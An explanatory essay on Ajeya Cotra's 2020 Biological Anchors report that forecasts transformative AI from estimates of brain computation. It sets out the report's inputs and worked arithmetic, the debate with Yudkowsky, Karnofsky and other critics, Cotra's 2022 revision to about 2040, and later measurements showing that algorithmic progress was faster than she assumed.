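# Cotra's Biological Anchors report: how it forecast AI, how it was criticised, and whether it anchored other people's timelines

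## How the report turned brain computation into a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra on when artificial intelligence might become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), and posted the drafts in September 2020 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI. Her median forecast was about 2050, meaning she thought AI was as likely as not to become that powerful by then.

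Open Philanthropy wanted a date because it affected what the organisation should fund. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said the question that mattered most was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. In a 2016 blog post, Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the organisation, had put the chance at 10% or more by 2036, and its grants already reflected that estimate. A good argument for the estimate would justify moving money from other causes to AI risk. It would also justify more specific grants, since people could already guess which institutions would build the technology and roughly how. If the answer had been 40 to 80 years, slower investments, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better.

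Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. She compared this effect to that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition specifies only the effect, not whether one program or many would produce it. To have something she could calculate, Cotra narrowed it to a single trained model, of the same general kind as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere. Such a model could be worse than humans at some things and far better at others.

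An "anchor" in the report's title is a number from biology that gives a rough idea of how much computation TAI might take. In psychology, anchoring is a bias: the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65, and paying volunteers for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

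### Two quantities, four inputs

Cotra told Filan about an earlier forecasting tradition, from the 1990s, which she associated with Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky. Forecasters estimated how fast the brain computes and asked when a machine that fast would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates for human-level AI tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She thought these forecasts left out the large cost of finding a brain-like program, without which a computer able to run one is of little use. Machine learning finds the program through training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, while working through huge amounts of data.

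Cotra counted the cost of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For every year to 2100 she compared two quantities:

- FLOP needed = FLOP needed with 2020 methods ÷ gains from algorithmic progress since 2020
- FLOP affordable = FLOP per dollar × dollars that a developer is willing to spend

The FLOP needed with 2020 methods is by far the most uncertain of the four inputs, and Cotra gave it a probability distribution spanning about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She projected a single path over time for each of the other three. The chance of TAI by a given year is roughly the share of the distribution that is affordable by then.

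Cotra estimated how much computation developers could afford by projecting its price and the spending on the largest training run, according to a 2022 visual guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. She projected that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. She reached that limit by assuming half as many orders of magnitude of progress over the next 80 years as in the previous 75. Spending would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a level she chose with projects such as the Manhattan Project in mind.

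Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, had less support. In a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she warns that she had done "very little research" into the subject and had given it the least thought of the four inputs. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which nobody could yet do for a transformative task. She added that some readers would want to adjust towards faster progress instead,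 and later data showed that progress was much faster.

### Six guesses at the training requirement

Nearly all the biological estimates start from one number, the computing speed of the human brain. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied it separately, and she took about 1e15 FLOP per second as the central estimate (1e15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros). The argument is that the brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, as Cotra pointed out to Filan, so the extra computation many people suspect happens inside neurons would dominate the total only if each neuron did over a thousand times as much as each synapse.

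She then set the speed of a transformative model at 1e16, ten times the brain's. Comparisons of cameras with eyes, and of other artefacts with their natural counterparts, suggested to her that human designs are a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's. She reduced this gap by one order of magnitude because the model would not have to do everything a brain does.

Three of the six anchors, the neural network anchors, build directly on this figure. In 2020 a network running at that speed would typically have had about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. More parameters need more data, and the cost of training follows:

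training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much subjective time the model must work through before it gets one useful signal about how well it is doing. A language model that predicts the next word gets this signal immediately. A program that plays StarCraft for ten minutes may get it only at the end of the game, and natural selection takes months or years to test an animal. The horizon can be much shorter than the task. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts twenty.

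Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem: training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model with at least 3e9 parameters running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, which would put it between a bee and a mouse. Her scaling rule, 1,700 times the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, gives about 6.5e10 data points. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per data point and 1e11 FLOP per second gives roughly 2e25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. If so, it is unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model, since the skill was not worth the money.

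For TAI itself, Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon is that people learn new skills from far less experience than machines do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that relies on language. A transformative model would probably have to learn efficiently too. Evolution seems to have tuned that ability over many generations, so it might take months or years of a model's behaviour to tell which of two versions learns better. The case for a short horizon is that predicting what comes next might teach a model most of what it needs, with only a little further training on longer tasks. Human overseers can also reward a promising step long before the result is known, and some long decisions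 can be broken down into short steps of reasoning. She divided the range into three bands, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year.

The other three anchors take different routes:

- For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's speed by the billion seconds (32 years) it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 1e24 FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because models were already using far more data than a person meets in a lifetime.
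- For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors. She assumed an average population of 1e21 creatures, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP per second), over 1e16 seconds. The product is 1e41 FLOP.
- The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

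Cotra also adjusted her estimates on economic grounds. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, had used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that if that much computation were enough for TAI, some company would already have built it. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 by a sliding amount. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and about 30% of the lifetime anchor's, whose median rose from 1e27 to 1e28. People who expected TAI within five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance. Cotra partly agreed when she spoke to Filan, and guessed that dropping the assumption would have made her dates five to ten years earlier.

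| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
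| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. She started with the anchor that required the most computation and worked down. She was 90% confident that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and 80% confident of the same for the long-horizon anchor. As a check, she tried equal weights, which left the median much the same but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years. This sensitivity is a weakness, because Open Philanthropy cared most about the early years.

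The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. Cotra thought 25% defensible but could not see an argument for 50%. She noted that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution used in one second, yet AlphaStar could do much more than a primitive jellyfish. If none of the anchors is enough, her model produces no TAI this century. But she let the 10% shrink to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs. Holding it at 10% would have lowered the probability of TAI by 2100 from about 80% to 70%.

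### One anchor, worked through

The medium-horizon anchor carries the most weight, and simple arithmetic is enough to turn it into a year. It starts at 3e34 FLOP, halves every two years and can fall at most a thousandfold, to 3e31. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP (a figure Cotra called optimistic), and that amount doubles every 2.5 years. Suppose that spending stands at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years from then on. For a year *t* this gives:

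- FLOP needed = 3e34 ÷ 2^((*t* − 2020)/2), but never less than 3e31
- FLOP affordable = 1e17 × 2^((*t* − 2020)/2.5) × 1e9 × 2^((*t* − 2025)/2)

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending | FLOP affordable | FLOP needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0e17 | $1 billion | 4.0e26 | 5.3e33 | 13 million-fold |
| 2030 | 1.6e18 | $5.7 billion | 9.1e27 | 9.4e32 | 100,000-fold |
| 2035 | 6.4e18 | $32 billion | 2.0e29 | 1.7e32 | 810-fold |
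| 2040 | 2.6e19 | $181 billion | 4.6e30 | 3.0e31 | 6.5-fold |
| 2043 | 5.9e19 | $512 billion | 3.0e31 | 3.0e31 | none |

Algorithmic progress stops in 2040, when ten halvings of the computation required reach the thousandfold limit. Affordable computation is then still too small by a factor of 6.5. From then on, only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets increase it, together multiplying it by about 1.87 a year, so it reaches the requirement three years later, around 2043.

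At 2020 prices, $1 billion bought 1e26 FLOP, which is 300 million times too little. Better algorithms supply a factor of 1,000 towards closing that gap, cheaper hardware about 590 and higher spending about 510, so the date depends almost equally on all three trends, and small changes in any of them shift it. Cotra mentioned a doubling time of 2.5 years for spending when she spoke to Filan, which would move the date to about 2045. Limiting spending to 1% of GDP could add a year or so, because the projected $512 billion is 1% of a $51 trillion economy, more than twice the size of America's in 2020. Cotra's own curves for algorithms and hardware level off gradually towards their ceilings instead of stopping abruptly. She also ran the calculation over the whole distribution for each anchor, while the calculation here uses only a midpoint of 3e34 FLOP.

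### The results and what they measure

Combining all the anchors gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, in the summary of Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra remembered the spreadsheet's median as 2053 and rounded it to 2050. She also published a conservative and an aggressive version, each built from inputs she thought someone could reasonably defend. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the three sets of results:

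| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The outer columns show how far the answer moves when Cotra changes the inputs within limits she finds plausible; they are not the ends of a confidence interval. For 2036, the probability ranges from almost negligible to nearly even odds. Changing one input at a time had a smaller effect. During the interview with Filan, Cotra removed algorithmic progress from the spreadsheet, and the chance of TAI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. Making spending double every year instead of every two and a half years raised it to 25%. She considered the brain's speed the most important input and the horizon length the second most important.

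All these dates are for the year when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the year TAI arrives. TAI could come sooner if, for instance, a collection of specialised models transformed the economy before any single model could. It could come later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments. For the largest computation requirements, the training run itself might also take years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her forecasting model overstated the chances of TAI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated them in the long term, when researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up 2020 methods.

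Cotra also conceded that the method barely depends on when it is used. Someone in 1960 with an estimate of the brain's speed and some learning theory could have calculated about the same requirement without knowing how good the algorithms of the day were. To compensate, she made the distribution for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference.

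Cotra's note on posting the drafts, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), describes the estimates as "very much in flux" and asks readers not to share the key graphs on social media, since the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In his summary in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the report the most informative forecast he had, but considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness. Cotra told Filan that people should have been very uncertain about the date before her report and should remain so after it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, rejected the method outright.

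## The argument over whether the method could work

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021, is mostly a dialogue in which he argues with past forecasters and a character named "OpenPhil". It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, which people in this debate treated as close enough to TAI. Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's forecast contains almost no information about when AGI will arrive, and that its date is too late.

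Yudkowsky's picture of how AGI arrives is much like Cotra's. The computing power available rises, the computing power required falls as researchers learn more, and eventually the two meet. Forecasters can graph the computing power available, but to graph the requirement they would have to know how fast knowledge grows and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew either. He compared the problem to a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum. Cotra used biology to estimate the equivalent starting point for AI.

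### Brains, watts and computation

Yudkowsky argued that brains and chips will use computation as differently as they use energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people don't know how either one turns computation into intelligence. He also argued that researchers, who invent and test designs, work so differently from natural selection that the computation evolution used is no guide to how much they will need.

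Karnofsky answered later that month, in a reply that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power, if they had shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met conditions like these and power did not.

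Alexander offered another analogy. A Victorian scientist wonders when people will build ships that travel through space, notices that the moon already does so, and extrapolates the growth of ocean liners until they are as big as the moon. Alexander fudged the extrapolation to give a date of 2052. The scientist's mistake is to track size when the obstacle is not knowing how rockets work. But computation, unlike size, can substitute for knowledge. Someone with enough of it could, in principle, rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared, without knowing how to design a mind.

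These replies defeat the comparison with watts and show that computation is worth forecasting if AI improves with it, but they don't show that the threshold for TAI lies near the brain's figure, as Cotra needed. Her evidence for that was comparisons between nature's designs and human ones, which span five orders of magnitude, and loose matches between AI systems and animals. Alexander could not tell in what sense AlphaStar was supposed to be as impressive as a honeybee. He still found the comparisons of designs reassuring, since nature's designs usually outperform human ones by a few orders of magnitude, and a forecaster can allow for an error of that size. Cotra's distribution does allow for it, but it is 22 orders of magnitude wide and so gives little information about the date. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises her model but doubts, given that width, that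 it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

### The record of earlier forecasts

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from what was known about the retina that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec therefore predicted AGI for about 2010, and was nearly right about the hardware but wrong about the AI. Cotra would say that he left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that each forecaster in this tradition fixes the last one's mistake and makes a similar one. In about 2006, somebody on the internet had replaced the brain's speed with the computation done by evolution, around 1e43 operations, and thought that this solved the problem.

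Several readers objected that he had misread Moravec. In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra and was by then her fiancé, quoted the sentence that seemed to be the source. In it, Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to be fast enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Another passage of the book puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. That date no longer looks foolish, since by 2026 Astral Codex Ten described mainstream estimates as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

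So Moravec's forecast, Yudkowsky's main example of failure, may turn out to be a success, but that would be little evidence for Cotra's model. Moravec left out training, which makes up nearly all of the computation in her model, so his forecast could come out right by luck. Christiano also asked what alternative was supposed to have done better. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that nobody can predict when such inventions will arrive until they are about two years away. He included a failed forecast of his own from 1999, when, aged 19, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control.

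Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters settle on a date that sounds reasonable. According to a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had said "within thirty years" in 1993, and Cotra's 2020 report forecast 2050. Yudkowsky joked that her rate of algorithmic progress was the sort of number a forecaster could adjust to make a model predict 30 years.

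The data fit the rule only roughly. Matthew Barnett plotted it against predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts and thought it held up well for a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed, and Barnett's own trend line gave a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. After Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

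Alexander tested the suspicion another way, by replacing Cotra's inputs with ones he preferred. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, made algorithms improve faster and hardware more slowly, and cut both economic growth and the share of GDP available for training. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes pull the date earlier and others later, so they partly cancel out, and the small shift doesn't show that the forecast is robust. A better test is whether the date recedes as time passes, as Platt's rule implies. Cotra thought that her method would have given a similar requirement in 1960, and her 2022 revision moved the date earlier.

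### New methods and the direction of the error

Yudkowsky argued from the history of AI methods that 2050 was too late an estimate. In 1988 a chess program searched through possible moves and needed no large training phase. The team that won the 2007 Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings averaged 107 models, because nobody then knew how to get better results by training one much larger model. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, came later. Yudkowsky expected more changes this large, especially if AGI was still 30 years away. He argued that because researchers look for the cheapest route, somebody would probably find a better one before anyone could afford the brain-sized training run in Cotra's calculation.

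For readers who insisted on using biology, he offered an estimate that moves between two anchors. The upper anchor is the compute needed to rerun evolution, which is what AGI might have required with the knowledge of 1960. The lower anchor is the compute needed to run a single brain. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, had already lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, and new knowledge should lower it further. He did not think much of this argument and called it a way to make mostly the same errors with a slightly better answer.

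Cotra's model represents progress in algorithms as a steady fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky argued that if a steady fall were enough to represent new inventions, a team using only the techniques of 2006 should be able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, with 8 to 16 times as much computation. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks more than a few layers deep. Cotra replied in the comments on his essay that her requirement for a given year assumes a strong team that starts with that year's knowledge, has as much money as it wants and works for two to five years, inventing things as it goes. The requirement is the computation in the cheapest plan that would succeed. She thought such a team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more computation, though she was unsure how much more. The counterexample doesn't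 apply to her definition, but the definition makes the rate of progress hard to measure, since nobody runs such projects.

Other commenters argued about how much new methods matter. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so hardware probably accounted for most of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any reasonable amount of computation would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each method benefits from more computation only up to a point, and that researchers find the next method soon after there is enough computation for it.

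Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, and with modern hardware it could have done so for less than a thousandth of the cost. These figures favour Shulman's side of the argument. Yudkowsky's side is supported by the fact that no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 algorithms up to the standard of 2015. The chess results support forecasting computation but also show why a single steady rate describes algorithmic progress poorly.

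They do not establish whether the forecast is too early or too late. New methods can also need more computation, as deep learning did, and the current one might never reach AGI. Karnofsky thought a new paradigm by 2040 was possible but saw no reason to expect it confidently, since neural networks had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. Alexander added that Moravec's mistake, as Yudkowsky told it, was to expect AI too soon. Anyone who cites that mistake as a precedent but says Cotra's date is too late is predicting the opposite error.

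The "OpenPhil" character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the same argument. If Cotra's route to AI would work, her figure is informative because it sets an upper limit on the compute needed, but if the route might not work, nobody can say that her date is predictably late. Yudkowsky conceded that this was partly fair and revised his position to say that the biological estimate, on its own terms, reveals very little about the date, and that 2050 is too late according to his own separate view of AI.

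Yudkowsky could consistently call the method uninformative and its 2050 estimate too late, just as someone who knows roughly how tall a building is can say that a number drawn from a hat is too high. But his claim that 2050 was too late then depends on his own view of timelines, which he did not lay out. He declined to give a median, saying only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050, so readers had no calculation to check.

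Yudkowsky also objected to using 2050 as a fallback for people who are unsure. Another character, Humbali, argues that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probabilities more widely and so move towards Open Philanthropy's later date. Yudkowsky answered with a much wider forecast, which has a median 50,000 years away and implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Doubt about one's own forecast is therefore no reason to move towards 2050 in particular. He said that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali, but he thought a long report full of alternative calculations would give its number more authority than it deserved.

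### An upper bound instead of a best guess

Karnofsky accepted many of these weaknesses. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay from around the same time, he said that TAI almost certainly won't come from one giant run of trial and error. He expected increasingly general systems to spread gradually, helped by new designs and data. He also agreed that the model omits factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of setting up training for some tasks. He thought the model was useful for showing when computation would be so plentiful that a continued absence of TAI would be surprising. He argued that by 2060, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems.

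| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

Yudkowsky had already objected that a soft upper bound assumes the method would work at that scale, which he thought was probably false. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing designs, with decades of further work, was a strong contender. Neither could prove his case in 2021, but later evidence has favoured Karnofsky. According to Astral Codex Ten in 2026, the relationship between scale and performance had mostly held.

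Even if the bound is sound, it gives a reason only to expect TAI by the time computation is ample, not to doubt that it will come much sooner. Karnofsky relied on a different argument when he resisted a probability above 50% for 2036, because every story he had heard of TAI by that year needed several uncertain things to go right. Cotra treated her median of 2050 as a central estimate, but the bounding argument alone gives no reason to adopt that year as a best guess.

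In February 2022, Alexander accepted that natural and artificial designs usually differ by a few orders of magnitude and that new methods tend to appear once the computation for them exists. He therefore did not make "an update of literally zero" on reading the report, but it changed his mind only a little. He already believed something similar, based on a survey of AI experts with a median forecast around 2060 and a forecasting site with a median in the 2040s.

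### Critics who kept more of the framework

Other critics in 2020–22 worked within Cotra's model but disagreed about which way it erred. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that its result mainly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper for decades. If computation stayed at its 2020 price while the other trends continued, the chance of TAI by 2100 fell to 34%. It rose to 52% if computation became about 860 times cheaper, and to 78% under Cotra's full price projection.

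Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. The criticism matters more for later dates. The probability for 2100 depends on the last part of a millionfold improvement in the price of computation, but the early probabilities and the median don't, because at one halving every 2.5 years the price falls only about 84-fold by 2036 and 7,000-fold by 2052. Nostalgebraist also complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two casually chosen numbers, and mentioned almost in passing algorithmic progress, an input that later proved badly wrong.

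Some objections to the evolution anchor also implied later dates. Jennifer Lin argued that the anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but omits the computation needed to simulate their environment. Other estimates that included an environment reached 1e45 and even 1e60 FLOP, compared with Cotra's 1e41. Higher figures could lower the chance of TAI by 2100, but they would barely change the median, because the anchor has only 10% of the weight and the computation it requires was already out of reach in 2050.

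David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to Cotra combining her anchors by averaging their distributions. He pointed out that the anchors are all estimates of the same quantity, and that the standard way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result. For example, if one anchor is centred on 1e31 FLOP and another on 1e38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, averaging keeps both peaks. Multiplying produces a single, narrower peak at about 3e34 FLOP, which is fairly unlikely under either anchor.

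Cotra's defenders answered that her anchors are rival accounts of what the first transformative model will be like. Since that model cannot need both a short horizon and a long one, they argued, multiplying the two distributions makes no sense. They were right that averaging by probability is the correct formula when exactly one of several hypotheses is true. But the average is then only as good as the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. Roodman more usefully suggested asking why the anchors disagreed so much. He preferred a single model with two levels of training, in which the inner level corresponds to a lifetime of learning and the outer one to evolution or to researchers' search for better designs. Forecasters could then use evidence to estimate how many designs researchers must try, instead of choosing between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

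Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, accepted Cotra's structure and disputed her most important input. He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that by 2020 a project like GPT-3 or AlphaStar could use 1e35 FLOP in place of 1e23. Then he asked what people would have built:

- a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, trained on 30,000 video games and on text, images and video
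- a language model with 1e17 parameters, with many copies organised into a bureaucracy that breaks large tasks into small ones
- a simulated evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate of the real one
- engineering software that designs and tests huge numbers of variants in detailed simulations
- simulated brains, based on scans and adjusted over many generations until one of them learns

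Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that something in this world would be transformative by the end of 2020. He said he would have given 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, since its median is near 1e35 FLOP.

Kokotajlo's examples make a vague disagreement precise, but they are weak evidence for his 90%. He described the essay as an intuition pump and did not show that any of the five projects would reach a particular level of ability. They could also all fail for the same reason, for example if useful long-term planning needs a kind of training that none of them provides. Cotra based her 50% on explicit assumptions about model size and horizon length, but she was so unsure of the horizon length that those assumptions could not rule out his answer. Kokotajlo calculated that putting 80% of the probability below 1e35 FLOP, with everything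 else unchanged, would move her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

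## Which inputs failed, and how the forecast was revised

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and described the shift as a gradual one with no single cause. Her figure for 2036 had been about 15%. To see how much evidence such a move requires, she compared the odds:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05

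What she had learned since 2020 therefore had to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If she started from the 18% in her spreadsheet, it would have to be about 2.5 times as likely.

### What changed between 2020 and 2022

The most important change was a lower threshold for TAI. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in machine-learning research would be enough. If the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made it ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. One field should also be easier to automate than all of them, so the first transformative model could be smaller and could learn from quicker training signals. A commenter objected that AI research is often short of computation as well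 as people, so automating the people would speed it up by much less than ten times.

The lower bar also weakened her main argument for long horizons, that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that this ability could be trained without a lot of compute. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability, because it could learn from the huge amount of existing code and stay close to the kind of work it was trained on.

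Cotra also gave explicit weight to a "GPT-N" anchor, which assumes that training TAI takes about as much computation as training a language model roughly the size of a brain. For her short-horizon anchor, she had assumed a typical horizon of 32 seconds, while a language model's is about one second. By her formula, the shorter horizon cuts the requirement from 1e31 FLOP to about 3e29.

Her remaining changes concerned the trends, which she no longer simply extrapolated. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more money for chips and research, and early AI systems to do some of the research. She also concluded that a 2020 dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. In the medium-horizon example, that correction alone moves the date from 2043 to late 2039. Finally, progress in deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster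 than forecasters predicted.

Cotra also had two reasons to make her forecast later, though she thought them much weaker than her reasons to make it earlier. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study had also found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameter count. She had assumed that data grew with the parameter count raised to the power 0.8, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought.

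Readers found the second point odd, since the study had shown how to train models with less compute. The finding makes the TAI forecast later only if the forecaster fixes the model's size in advance, as Cotra did by basing it on the brain. If the forecaster fixes the level of performance instead, the finding makes the forecast earlier.

They also questioned the shape of her new forecast. Her probability was 10% by 2026, rose only five percentage points over the next four years, and then rose 20 over the six after that. Cotra replied that the 2026 figure seemed a bit high, and that her intuitions about it changed from day to day.

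Her list did not include a higher underlying rate of algorithmic progress. One commenter had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year, and asked whether she still assumed two and a half years.

### Assumed and actual growth

That rate turned out to be the least accurate of her trend assumptions. In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions, and those of a successor model, with Epoch AI's data. The comparison uses effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

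| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Over five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold at the assumed rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

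The study of image classifiers that she relied on implies a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper chips, would have given a saving only a quarter as large over the study's seven years. Cotra assumed a slower rate than the study's, which explains a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, again on a logarithmic scale. The rest is the difference between the study's rate and the one Epoch AI measured.

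Alexander attributes that difference to the difficulty of the task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 system was an easy task by 2019. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and found that the computation required for a given level of performance halved every nine months, which is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. So the problem was probably the fixed, outdated standard of performance, not the use of image data.

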